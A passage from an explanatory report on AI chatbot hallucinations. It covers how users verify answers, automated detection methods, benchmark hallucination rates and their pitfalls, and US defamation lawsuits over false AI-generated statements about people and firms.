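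Asking a chatbot whether it is sure has a similar weakness, because the same model produces the reassurance. Displayed confidence ratings can also mislead. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users and found that they interpreted such ratings in conflicting ways. Some read a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. In the team's experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source labels had a small effect on how people judged a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether its answer was correct.

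Better evidence supports consulting a different AI system. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered half of the questions correctly, and let them use any other source. People who consulted other AI tools were more often right. Visiting ordinary websites made no measurable difference to accuracy, which seems to count against checking sources by hand.

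The result is less discouraging given that the researchers chose questions on which search results conflict, and that the chatbot's wrong answers were the most common misleading ones in those results. Consulting another AI system clearly helped only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, neither other AI tools nor ordinary websites made a statistically significant difference. A second system may reassure a user who already has the right answer, but this experiment gives little reason to rely on it to catch a false one, and both systems can draw on the same inaccurate web page.

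### Automated detection

Checking by hand is slow, so researchers have built programs that flag doubtful claims. Some sample several answers to the same question and compare them. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such methods. SelfCheckGPT flags sentences on which the answers disagree, and semantic entropy measures how far the answers differ in meaning.

To compute semantic entropy, a program collects several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same thing. In the version that *OpenHalDet* (2026) uses to compare detectors, two answers mean the same if each implies the other. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. If p_c is the total for group c, the entropy is:

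H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Suppose we ask a model for someone's birthday ten times and weight each answer equally. If all ten answers agree, their entropy, H, is 0. If five give one date, three give a second and two give a third, H is about 1.03. If all ten differ, H is about 2.30. A higher H means a greater risk of hallucination.

This method misses any falsehood that the model repeats consistently. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured the problem on seven datasets. Depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers had the same meaning, making H zero, for 39% to 99% of the questions that led to hallucinations, with the highest share for financial summaries. In these cases, the probabilities of individual tokens still helped somewhat to detect hallucinations on six of the datasets, but on those six, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated answers looked more certain than the typical sound answer.

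For long answers, a program has to score each claim separately. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) does this by sampling 25 answers to the same prompt and recording whether each supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The entropy of these labels can mislead on its own, because it is zero both when all 25 answers support the claim and when all 25 contradict it.

Other programs, including FActScore and SAFE, automate the manual procedure by extracting the claims from an answer, searching for evidence and judging each claim against it. They can catch a falsehood that the model repeats consistently, as long as the evidence is sound. However, they are expensive to run. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and calls to a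 model.

Obeso and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation. They trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal state as it generates text, to flag invented names, dates and citations. On long answers from the open model Llama-3.3-70B, their best probe scored 0.90 and semantic entropy scored 0.71, where the score is the chance that a detector ranks a random invented item above a random genuine one. With each detector's threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine items, the probe caught 72% of the invented ones and semantic entropy caught 39%.

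These figures depend on labels from another AI system, Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web to check each item. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, this process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Users of commercial chatbots can't access the internal state that a probe reads. However, Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one open model worked nearly as well on text from another one.

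A greater problem for third parties is that the probes are designed to detect invented items, and a conflated answer may contain none. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reliably identify such errors.

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when most claims are true. Imagine one that flags 80% of false claims (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of true ones (its specificity). If 5% of 1,000 claims are false, the results are:

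| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or 30%, are correct. Deleting every flagged claim would remove 95 true statements along with the 40 false ones, so it makes more sense to treat an alarm as a reason to look the claim up. The detector is still useful, since only 1.2% of the claims it passes are false, compared with 5% before checking. If 30% of the claims were false instead of 5%, 77% of its alarms would be correct.

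Real detectors show the same pattern. In *HalluDetect*, Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025) tested three detectors on 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot about Indian consumer law. Two existing detectors caught 97% and 98% of the hallucinations, but only 31% and 28% of their alarms were correct. They often flagged suggestions and polite questions. The researchers' own system, also called HalluDetect, grades the severity of each suspected error and discards the minor ones. About 54% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 81% or 94% of the hallucinations, depending on the language model it used. The annotators worked from HalluDetect's output, which may have biased the results in its favour.

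Obeso and colleagues had models automatically stop and abstain on SimpleQA questions whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. When this reduced hallucinations meaningfully, it also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

### How often users check

Most chatbot users say they check answers at least sometimes. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified answers, 14 said they always did, and the other 95% or so said they sometimes did. Looking for more information online was among the most common methods, and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common.

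Records of what people do suggest that they check much less often. Pew Research Center found that people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% for those who saw no summary, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. The article reports that the study tracked 900 American adults in March 2025 and that they clicked the summary's own links about 1% of the time. Some of the gap between 8% and 15% may reflect the questions people ask, since a summary may appear more often when a short answer is enough.

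Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. Users visibly checked facts in 8.7% of them. The share was 5.5% when Claude produced an item such as a document or code, and 9.2% otherwise. These figures miss anyone who checked in another window, and users who ask for code may test it by running it instead.

People do not always open sources, even when asked to judge accuracy. In a very small study, Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students' rates of clicking on references and hovering over them were below 25% for every chatbot. Both rates were highest for ChatGPT, where the students clicked about 12% of the time. They were mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from chatbots with poor references.

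The experiment by Yazan and colleagues provides the most detail, because a browser extension recorded which sites people visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. People looked more often when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but not detectably more often when its answer was wrong. These participants probably checked more than they would have at home, since they knew they were being tracked, had a search button on the page and earned a small reward for accuracy.

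## Measuring how often a system makes things up

Users check only a small part of what they read, so most of a system's errors reach them uncorrected. Published hallucination rates include figures as low as 1% and as high as 88%. Some of that spread comes from differences in model quality, and much of the rest comes from which questions the testers chose, whether the system could search, how they scored questions the system declined to answer, and what total they divided the errors by.

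### What to divide by

Suppose two models are asked the same 1,000 questions and each gets 600 right. Model A guesses wrongly on 200 and abstains on the other 200, while Model B is wrong on 40 and abstains on 360.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong | 200 | 40 |
| Abstained | 200 | 360 |
| Accuracy (right answers ÷ all questions) | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 20% | 4% |
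| Wrong answers ÷ answers given | 25% | 6% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 50% | 10% |

Both models have the same accuracy, but A gives five times as many false answers. All three error rates in the lower rows differ between the models, and any of them may be called the "hallucination rate".

A firm that wants to know how many false answers its customers will get needs false answers as a share of all questions, 20% or 4%. A reader who already has an answer needs them as a share of answers given, because the abstentions no longer matter. False answers as a share of questions not answered correctly measure how often the model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. Multiplying that percentage by the share of questions the model failed to get right gives false answers as a share of all questions. For A, that is 50% × 40% = 20%.

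The share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly can rise even when the model improves. If A learned the answers to 150 of the questions on which it used to abstain, it would have 750 right answers, 200 wrong answers and 50 abstentions. It would give as many false answers as before, but this rate would rise from 50% to 80%.

When answers are long, evaluators must also choose whether to count individual claims or whole responses. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a 2025 chart from the GPT-5 generation, reports both measures. With gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. With the older o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. Responses from gpt-5-thinking contained 7.2 correct claims on average, which implies roughly 34 incorrect claims per 100 responses.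 Only about five in 100 responses had a major error, so most of the incorrect claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses.

### A hard test of general facts

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a test whose results often appear in news about new models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design. A program wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Each question has one short, exact answer that only an expert would be likely to know. The team tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard for them.

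The models have no search tool and must rely on what they learned in training. Their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of responses in these four groups:

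- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate here excludes correct answers. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1, which removes questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, adds new ones, and fixes ambiguous ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model is now asked each of 3,000 private questions once.

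Keeping the questions private guards against models having seen them in training, though there is little sign that such exposure had distorted the scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

The table gives results from autumn 2026. Figures marked "about" follow from the published ones by arithmetic.

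| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | about 48% | about 2% | 4% |

The figures for Opus and the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). For OpenAI's newest models, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and a partial answer or none to the rest, so the rate is not the share of all its answers that are false. Astra is second only to Fable in accuracy. If its accuracy falls between those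 of Opus and Fable, it was wrong on between 12% and 21% of all questions.

Opus has a lower hallucination rate than Fable but gives more wrong answers, because there are more questions it can't answer correctly and may guess at. The Gemini models decline to answer much more often. Out of every 100 questions, Carbon gets 21 fewer right than Fable and about seven fewer wrong.

Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point per error, which in the scoring scheme of Kalai and colleagues amounts to asking a model to answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Fable leads on this score with 67, ahead of Carbon with 54 and Argon with 46. With a penalty of three points per error, all three would score between about 42 and 44. With nine points, Argon would lead with about 29 and Fable would fall to about −29. Models that knew about the heavier penalty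 might abstain more, so the recalculated scores don't predict how they would do under it. Few people in Jonathan Turley's position would accept a one-point penalty, which treats a false accusation as no worse than a missed chance to give a right answer.

A low hallucination rate isn't evidence that a model knows much. The third-lowest rate on the current board, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. On an earlier version of the board, Artificial Analysis listed another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, at 1%. A program that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which Jackson and colleagues note would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

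The rate also changes with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium. Fable's results are for a service that can pass a question to a different model. When the firm tested the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June, 9% of the questions went to Claude Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anyone quoting a figure therefore needs to give the setting and test version along with the model's name.

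Models have improved a great deal on this test, mainly because their knowledge has grown. In November 2025 only three models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to nearly half of all questions. Fable's 12% a year later was on a harder set of questions. Guessing has fallen less steadily. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored seven points higher overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain.

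### Search, graders and sample size

AA-Omniscience switches search off to measure what a model has learned. Most people now use systems that can search, and search usually helps. In its safety documentation for ChatGPT agent, a product that can always browse the web, OpenAI notes that its o3 model does better on two fact tests with browsing than without. Search also helps on Google's own benchmark of factual accuracy, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. The article also notes that Google's model ranks first on this benchmark. A provider that designs a test decides what counts as an error, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

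A provider may draw its test questions from real use. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI measured factual errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, using a grading model that could search the web. This is closer to what users experience than an expert quiz, but outsiders can't inspect the conversations or repeat the measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a hallucination section on cases that users flagged. These cases can show whether a new model repeats known mistakes, but they can't give an overall error rate, because users flag only the errors they notice and can easily miss a plausible falsehood about a stranger.

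Most large tests now rely on a model as the grader, because people are slow and expensive. Jackson and colleagues compared several candidate graders with human grading and chose the one that agreed best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. No grader is perfect, and its mistakes matter most when the true error rate is low. Imagine a grader that catches 95% of false answers and wrongly marks 2% of true ones as false:

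- true error rate 40%: reported rate = 0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 2% = 39.2%
- true error rate 2%: reported rate = 0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 2% = 3.9%

The grader's estimate of the error rate is almost exactly right for the poor system but nearly twice the true rate for the good one. As systems improve, mistakes by graders and in answer keys account for a growing share of the measured error rate.

Chance also affects hallucination rates, and by more than the size of a test suggests. Fable failed to answer about 21% of 3,000 questions correctly, and its hallucination rate is calculated from only those 630 or so. A different set of equally hard questions could easily have moved the rate four percentage points either way. The difference between Fable's 57% and Astra's 59% is therefore too small to be meaningful, but both rates are so far above Carbon's 11% that chance can't explain it.

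### Law

Legal research suits this kind of measurement because a cited case either exists or doesn't, and anyone with access to a legal database can read what it decided. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024) asked general-purpose models specific questions about randomly chosen American federal cases, such as which judge wrote the opinion. It found hallucination rates of 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2, as cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026). These numbers are still among the most quoted, but they describe 2023 models that answered without looking anything up, not current systems.

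Commercial legal research tools retrieve cases and other legal material from a database before they answer. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues put just over 200 questions to three of these tools and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes this range in the present tense, but the researchers ran their tests in 2024 and the products have changed since then.

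Two of the tools had almost the same rate, about 17%, but behaved quite differently. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers or none to more than 60%. If the rate is calculated as Artificial Analysis does, as a share of the questions not answered accurately, it is about 49% for Lexis+ AI and at most 22% for Ask Practical Law AI. A lawyer comparing the two would want to know that Lexis+ AI was far more likely to be useful, but also more likely to give a bad answer when it lacked a good one.

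A newer test, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, grades whole pieces of legal work. Artificial Analysis built it with the legal AI company Harvey, and it has 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. Three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria and check it against the documents supplied with the task. Work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. A court or client would take a similar view. Work can also fail by leaving something out, so the score is not a hallucination rate.

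Lou and Shin argue that legal tests make models look better than they are, because the questions come from legal experts who have already selected and ordered the relevant facts. People without a lawyer tend to bury important facts in a long story, omit others and start from mistaken ideas about the law. When Lou and Shin altered multiple-choice law exam questions to resemble such accounts, all three models did worse. They also cite work by Yang and colleagues in which models filled in missing facts without saying so and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. Results on well-prepared questions are therefore a fair guide for a law firm but probably too optimistic for a tenant fighting an eviction.

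### News

The European Broadcasting Union's 2025 study, led by the BBC, is the largest in which professional journalists graded AI assistants' answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and graded about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Voronoi, a data graphics site, describes this figure as the share of cases in which assistants misrepresented the news.

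That description is less precise than the study. The 45% includes answers with missing, misleading or incorrect sourcing, which the journalists found in 31% of answers. They found significant accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%. An answer could have both faults. The 20% figure is more relevant for someone worried about false statements.

In an earlier study, published in February 2025, the BBC asked the same four assistants 100 questions about the news and found significant problems in 51% of answers. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article. Such errors matter to the people quoted and to the BBC, even when the rest of the answer is correct.

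Both studies tested consumer products that could search the web, which makes them more realistic than AA-Omniscience. But the broadcasters chose the questions, and they compete with AI assistants for audiences. Their journalists also graded the answers by editorial standards that many readers would not apply. The products date from late 2024 and mid-2025 and are several generations old, so neither figure is a reliable guide to how assistants perform at the end of 2026.

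### Invented references in scholarly work

Studies of references usually report errors as a share of all the references checked, which makes their results easy to interpret. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write 84 short papers on 42 topics and looked up all 636 works that it cited. They found that 55% of the works cited by GPT-3.5 and 18% of those cited by GPT-4 did not exist. Among the citations to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained errors, such as the wrong volume or year. A checker who stops looking when the details don't match would therefore mistake some real works for fabricated ones.

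The rate of invention varies greatly by subject. Linardon and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews about mental disorders and found that about 20% of its 176 references were invented. The share was 6% for major depression, which has a very large literature, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. The theory of Kalai and colleagues would suggest this pattern, with more invention where there is less training text, but three topics and one model are limited evidence.

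By the time a paper is finished, its authors have had the chance to remove false references. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection software, scanned the 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 conference of NeurIPS, a leading venue for AI research, and confirmed about 100 invented citations in roughly 50 of them. That is about 1% of papers and a far smaller share of references, since a typical paper cites dozens of works. These rates depend on how often models invent references, how many authors used a model for them and how many checked. They also leave out any invented citations the software missed.

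US courts had found invented cases in filings more than 1,000 times by June 2026, according to UNC Law Library. Nobody knows how many filings relied on generated text, so the rate of invented cases can't be calculated from this count.

### False statements about private people

The errors that matter most to third parties, false statements about named people who are not famous, have hardly been measured. Among the established tests, OpenAI's PersonQA comes closest, but it is built on publicly available facts about people. In 2025, OpenAI reported that without browsing, o3 answered 33% of its questions wrongly and o4-mini 48%. These are old models, and the test is a poor guide to errors about a plumber or a school secretary, about whom hardly any facts are public. Google's benchmark checks what models remember against Wikipedia, where most people have no article.

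The gap exists partly because a test needs an answer key, and for a private person only that person, or a closed record, may hold the answers. To compile a key, researchers would have to collect the kind of information that data protection law restricts. Volunteers could instead ask several chatbots questions about their own lives and grade the answers. But volunteers are probably easier to find online than the average person, so this would still leave out many of the people about whom the models have the least information.

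Indirect evidence suggests that the rate could be high for models that seldom abstain. Brzezinka's small Polish models almost never refused to answer, even when asked about an athlete who did not exist. The leading chatbots abstain far more readily and can search. But when they search, they may confuse people who share a common name, and a test of what models remember cannot detect that error.

A useful measurement would also have to distinguish errors by the damage they do. AA-Omniscience counts a wrong birthplace and a false claim that someone is a sex offender as one incorrect answer each. A high overall error rate could therefore overstate the danger if nearly all errors about private people were trivial, while a low rate could still include a few ruinous accusations.

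### From a test result to ordinary use

Artificial Analysis's figures can't show what users encounter in real-world use, though Voronoi presented a December 2025 snapshot of them that way. Artificial Analysis chose questions that leading models found hard and gave the models no search tool. Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that their results apply to questions of a different difficulty.

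The difficulty of the questions can have a large effect on the error rate. Suppose that 5% of what people ask is as hard as the test, and that a system gets 12% of those questions wrong but only 0.5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is then 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 1.1%, less than a tenth of its rate on the test. The 5% and the 0.5% are invented, and nobody can convert the test rate into the overall rate without real values for them.

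Ordinary use can also be harder than a test. Users leave out facts, build false assumptions into their questions and ask for long answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong. Artificial Analysis tells models that abstaining is better than guessing, but users rarely do. A hard test is therefore more useful for comparing models under the same conditions than for predicting how often a particular user will get a false answer.

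A low error rate still produces many false answers when enough people use the system. At a rate of 1.1%, a service that answers a million questions a day gives 11,000 false answers a day, or about four million a year. This calculation is sound when the rate was measured on the same kind of questions the service answers, which was not true of the estimate for Google that followed the Oumi study. If one in 10,000 of those false answers accused a real person of a crime, the service would make about 400 such accusations a year.

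An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose a system answers questions about 10,000 small firms and 1% of its answers are false. The errors might be spread evenly, so that one in every 100 answers about each firm is false. Or they might all concern the same 100 firms, with every answer about them false, perhaps because each shares its name with a firm that was in trouble. The second pattern is more likely when the system conflates firms, since its searches keep returning the same pages, and it is much worse for the firms affected.

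A firm cannot learn from a published rate which group it is in. It has to ask the system questions about itself, in the various ways a customer might, and count the false answers. Even a clean result has limits, because a system that gave false answers to 5% of such questions at random would still answer 60 of them correctly about one time in 20.

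## Deciding whether a false answer is defamatory in the United States

A firm that finds false accusations about itself in a chatbot's answers may not have a defamation claim. Each US state has its own defamation law, and the US Supreme Court has limited all of them to protect free speech. The plaintiff (the person or firm suing) usually has to show that the answer was a statement of fact about them, that someone else received it, that a reasonable reader would have believed it, that the defendant was at fault, and that the plaintiff suffered harm.

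Three lawsuits show how these questions apply to generated text. Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist, Fred Riehl, a false summary of a court case. According to the summary, Walters was accused of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google over 22 answers from its AI products. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota company that installs solar panels, sued Google over AI Overviews that described a nonexistent government lawsuit against the company.

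### How far the cases have got

The outcomes differ partly because the judges ruled at different stages. A defendant can first file a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff would have no claim even if the facts alleged in the complaint were true. If the motion fails, the two sides exchange documents and answer questions under oath in discovery. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, arguing that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter.

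OpenAI won summary judgment against Walters in a Georgia court on 19 May 2025, after discovery. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the main passages of the ruling. Goldman, a law professor, thinks Walters's case was so weak that the ruling offers only limited guidance for other cases.

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026, before any discovery. The Delaware judge applied a standard that lets a suit proceed if the plaintiff could possibly win. Federal courts are stricter and require a complaint to be plausible. Adams did not decide whether Starbuck's allegations are true and left most of Google's objections for later in the case.

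No court appears to have ruled on the substance of Wolf River's claim. Wolf River served its complaint on 14 March 2025 with a letter claiming $24.7 million in damages. Google had 30 days to move the case from state to federal court once it learned that enough money was at stake for a federal court to hear it, but it did not file its notice until 9 June. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts because Google had missed the deadline, as Eugene Volokh reports in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*. The case seems to be still pending there.

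James Keene sued over AI Overviews that described him as a murderer. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in Chicago, allowed most of the suit to proceed on 14 September 2026. Durkin applied the stricter federal standard, so his ruling is probably a better guide than the Delaware one to how other courts will treat AI Overviews.

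### A statement of fact about the plaintiff

Only a false statement of fact can be defamatory. According to Starbuck's complaint, Google's chatbot Bard would argue in 2023 for his execution if a user asked it to. An argument of that kind is an opinion, however alarming, and it is not among the 22 outputs on which he bases his claim. Those date from August to October 2025, and all of them make claims that evidence could prove or disprove. Grouped by subject, the list in Adams looks like this:

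| False claim about Starbuck | Outputs | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct, including rape and abuse of a minor | 9 | 14 August (three), 21 August (two), 26 August, 9 September, 1 October, 9 October |
| Involvement in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 | 4 | 15, 20, 21 and 27 August |
| Stalking, harassment or abusive behaviour, in two cases towards an ex-wife who does not exist | 3 | 15, 16 and 19 August |
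| A criminal record, including convictions for assault and for violating a restraining order | 3 | 19 August (two), 9 October |
| Abuse and neglect, according to his nanny | 1 | 14 August |
| Pretending to have served in the military | 1 | 14 August |
| Shooting a man in the leg and pleading guilty to reckless endangerment | 1 | 17 October |

Google does not argue that any of these claims is true. It also accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that point.

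Wolf River's case is simpler, because lawsuits by a state's attorney general are public. Wolf River Electric's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), quotes the claim, from several overviews, that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. One overview dated the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024, and some described the company as a lender, although it does not lend money. The attorney general did sue other solar companies in 2022 and four solar lenders in 2024, so the overviews appear to conflate Wolf River with those companies. Two of the four pages cited by the first overview do not mention Wolf River.

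A true statement is not defamatory, even if it is damaging. One overview about Keene stated that he "was convicted of drug trafficking". Durkin did not let the claim over that statement proceed, probably because Keene had pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiring to distribute drugs. The conviction has since come off his record.

When a model conflates two people, it can also be unclear whom a statement is about. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 because Bing had merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. A reader who saw the sentence about the conviction directly after the educator's job title would have taken it to be about him, though Microsoft could have argued that it was true of the other man. In 2024 the court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so the case produced no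 public ruling on this question.

### Communication to someone else

A false statement must reach at least one person other than the plaintiff, a requirement lawyers call publication. Walters could identify only one such person, Riehl. People who ask a chatbot about themselves and save the answer can prove what it generated, but not that anyone else read it.

Wolf River Electric has much better evidence. One customer sent a sales representative a screenshot of an overview, and others mentioned the supposed lawsuit when they cancelled or refused to sign. A Reddit user repeated the claim in February 2025. Another user, who had just interviewed for a job with the company, replied that there were "major red flags".

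Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the 22 outputs. His complaint mentions his children and colleagues, and two unnamed people who approached him in 2025. One asked about assault allegations she had read in a Google AI product, and the other believed Starbuck had taken part in the Capitol riot. The complaint also alleges that Google's AI gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users.

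That number came from the AI itself. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe this output while also claiming that the AI routinely produced falsehoods about him. Adams replied that rejecting the figure would mean assuming that the AI's answers were never true, and a judge can't draw inferences against the plaintiff on a motion to dismiss. It was possible that the AI tracked its users, had counted them correctly and had not been manipulated by Starbuck. The figure therefore supported an inference that someone other than Starbuck had seen at least some of the 22 outputs.

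The low standard may have required that conclusion, but the model's user count is very poor evidence. A language model generates a user count the same way it generates a birthday. It cannot count other people's conversations unless the provider gives it access to records of them, and an exact figure is no more likely to be true than a round one. Google's logs, if it kept them, would be far more reliable, and Starbuck can now ask for them in discovery. He may need them, because his lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that identifying the two unnamed people could be a problem.

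Adams also worried that Google's position would make plaintiffs describe how each of thousands or millions of readers came across a statement. Courts don't demand that of someone suing a newspaper, because they presume that somebody read the statement. The comparison with newspapers is less convincing for a chatbot, because its answers vary from one user to the next.

A screenshot posted by a stranger avoids the problem. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot's claim that he had joined the Capitol riot. He told Fortune that he learned of the claim when a Harley-Davidson dealership, unhappy with his campaign against the company's diversity policies, posted a screenshot of the answer to attack him. Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025, before any court ruled on his suit.

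### Whether a reasonable reader would believe it

Walters lost on this question largely because Riehl, the only person who read the accusation, had reason to doubt it. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", and he had seen repeated disclaimers. He also knew that the training data for the version he was using predated the lawsuit. He had received some responses stating that ChatGPT could not provide the information he wanted. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the accusation as a statement of "actual facts" without trying to verify it, and that Riehl had not believed it.

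The second half of that reasoning may not apply elsewhere. In Delaware, according to Adams, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that any reader believed the statement. The first half depends on evidence about what the reader knew and saw. Adams declined Google's request to accept the wording of its disclaimers without proof, because there was no evidence yet of which warnings had appeared to the people who read about Starbuck.

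Durkin's ruling on Keene deals with the argument more directly. Google claimed that every AI Overview carries a disclaimer warning of possible mistakes, but Keene said that his lawyer's test searches had produced none. Durkin did not consider the disclaimer because that factual dispute had to be resolved later. Google also argued that users could easily have checked the overviews against the Wikipedia page they linked to. Durkin answered that many ordinary users would not check without a reason to doubt what they had read, and that citations make further research seem unnecessary. The Pew Research Center's finding that people rarely click the links in Google's AI summaries supports that view.

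Durkin also explained why Walters' defeat did not settle Keene's case. Riehl had deliberately asked a chatbot to produce a piece of work and had received many signs that it was unreliable. But according to the passages that Reason quotes, a person who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google is "seeking factual information, not AI work product". A search company that advertises its results as reliable may therefore have more trouble than a chatbot company arguing that nobody should have believed them.

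Wolf River Electric alleges that the disclaimer on Google's AI overviews was visible only to people who clicked "Show more". The disclaimer described generative AI as experimental and told readers to consult a professional for legal advice. If that is accurate, the warning was much weaker than the ones Riehl saw, and it did not mention that the facts might be wrong.

Whether a prominent disclaimer should be enough to avoid liability is a harder question. Goldman observes that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough, such lawsuits are pointless. Volokh argued against that result in *Large Libel Models?*, a 2023 law review article on AI companies' liability for their systems' output. A person who repeats an accusation and adds that it may be wrong can still be liable, and in Volokh's view the same should be true of a company. Readers also can't tell from a general warning which sentence is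 false, so they may reasonably keep relying on answers that are usually right. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes the Walters decision as reassuring for developers but narrow, and notes that it leaves open cases in which users don't know about hallucinations.

### Fault when nobody wrote the sentence

The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on whether the plaintiff is a public figure. Public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require. Private plaintiffs can generally succeed by proving negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

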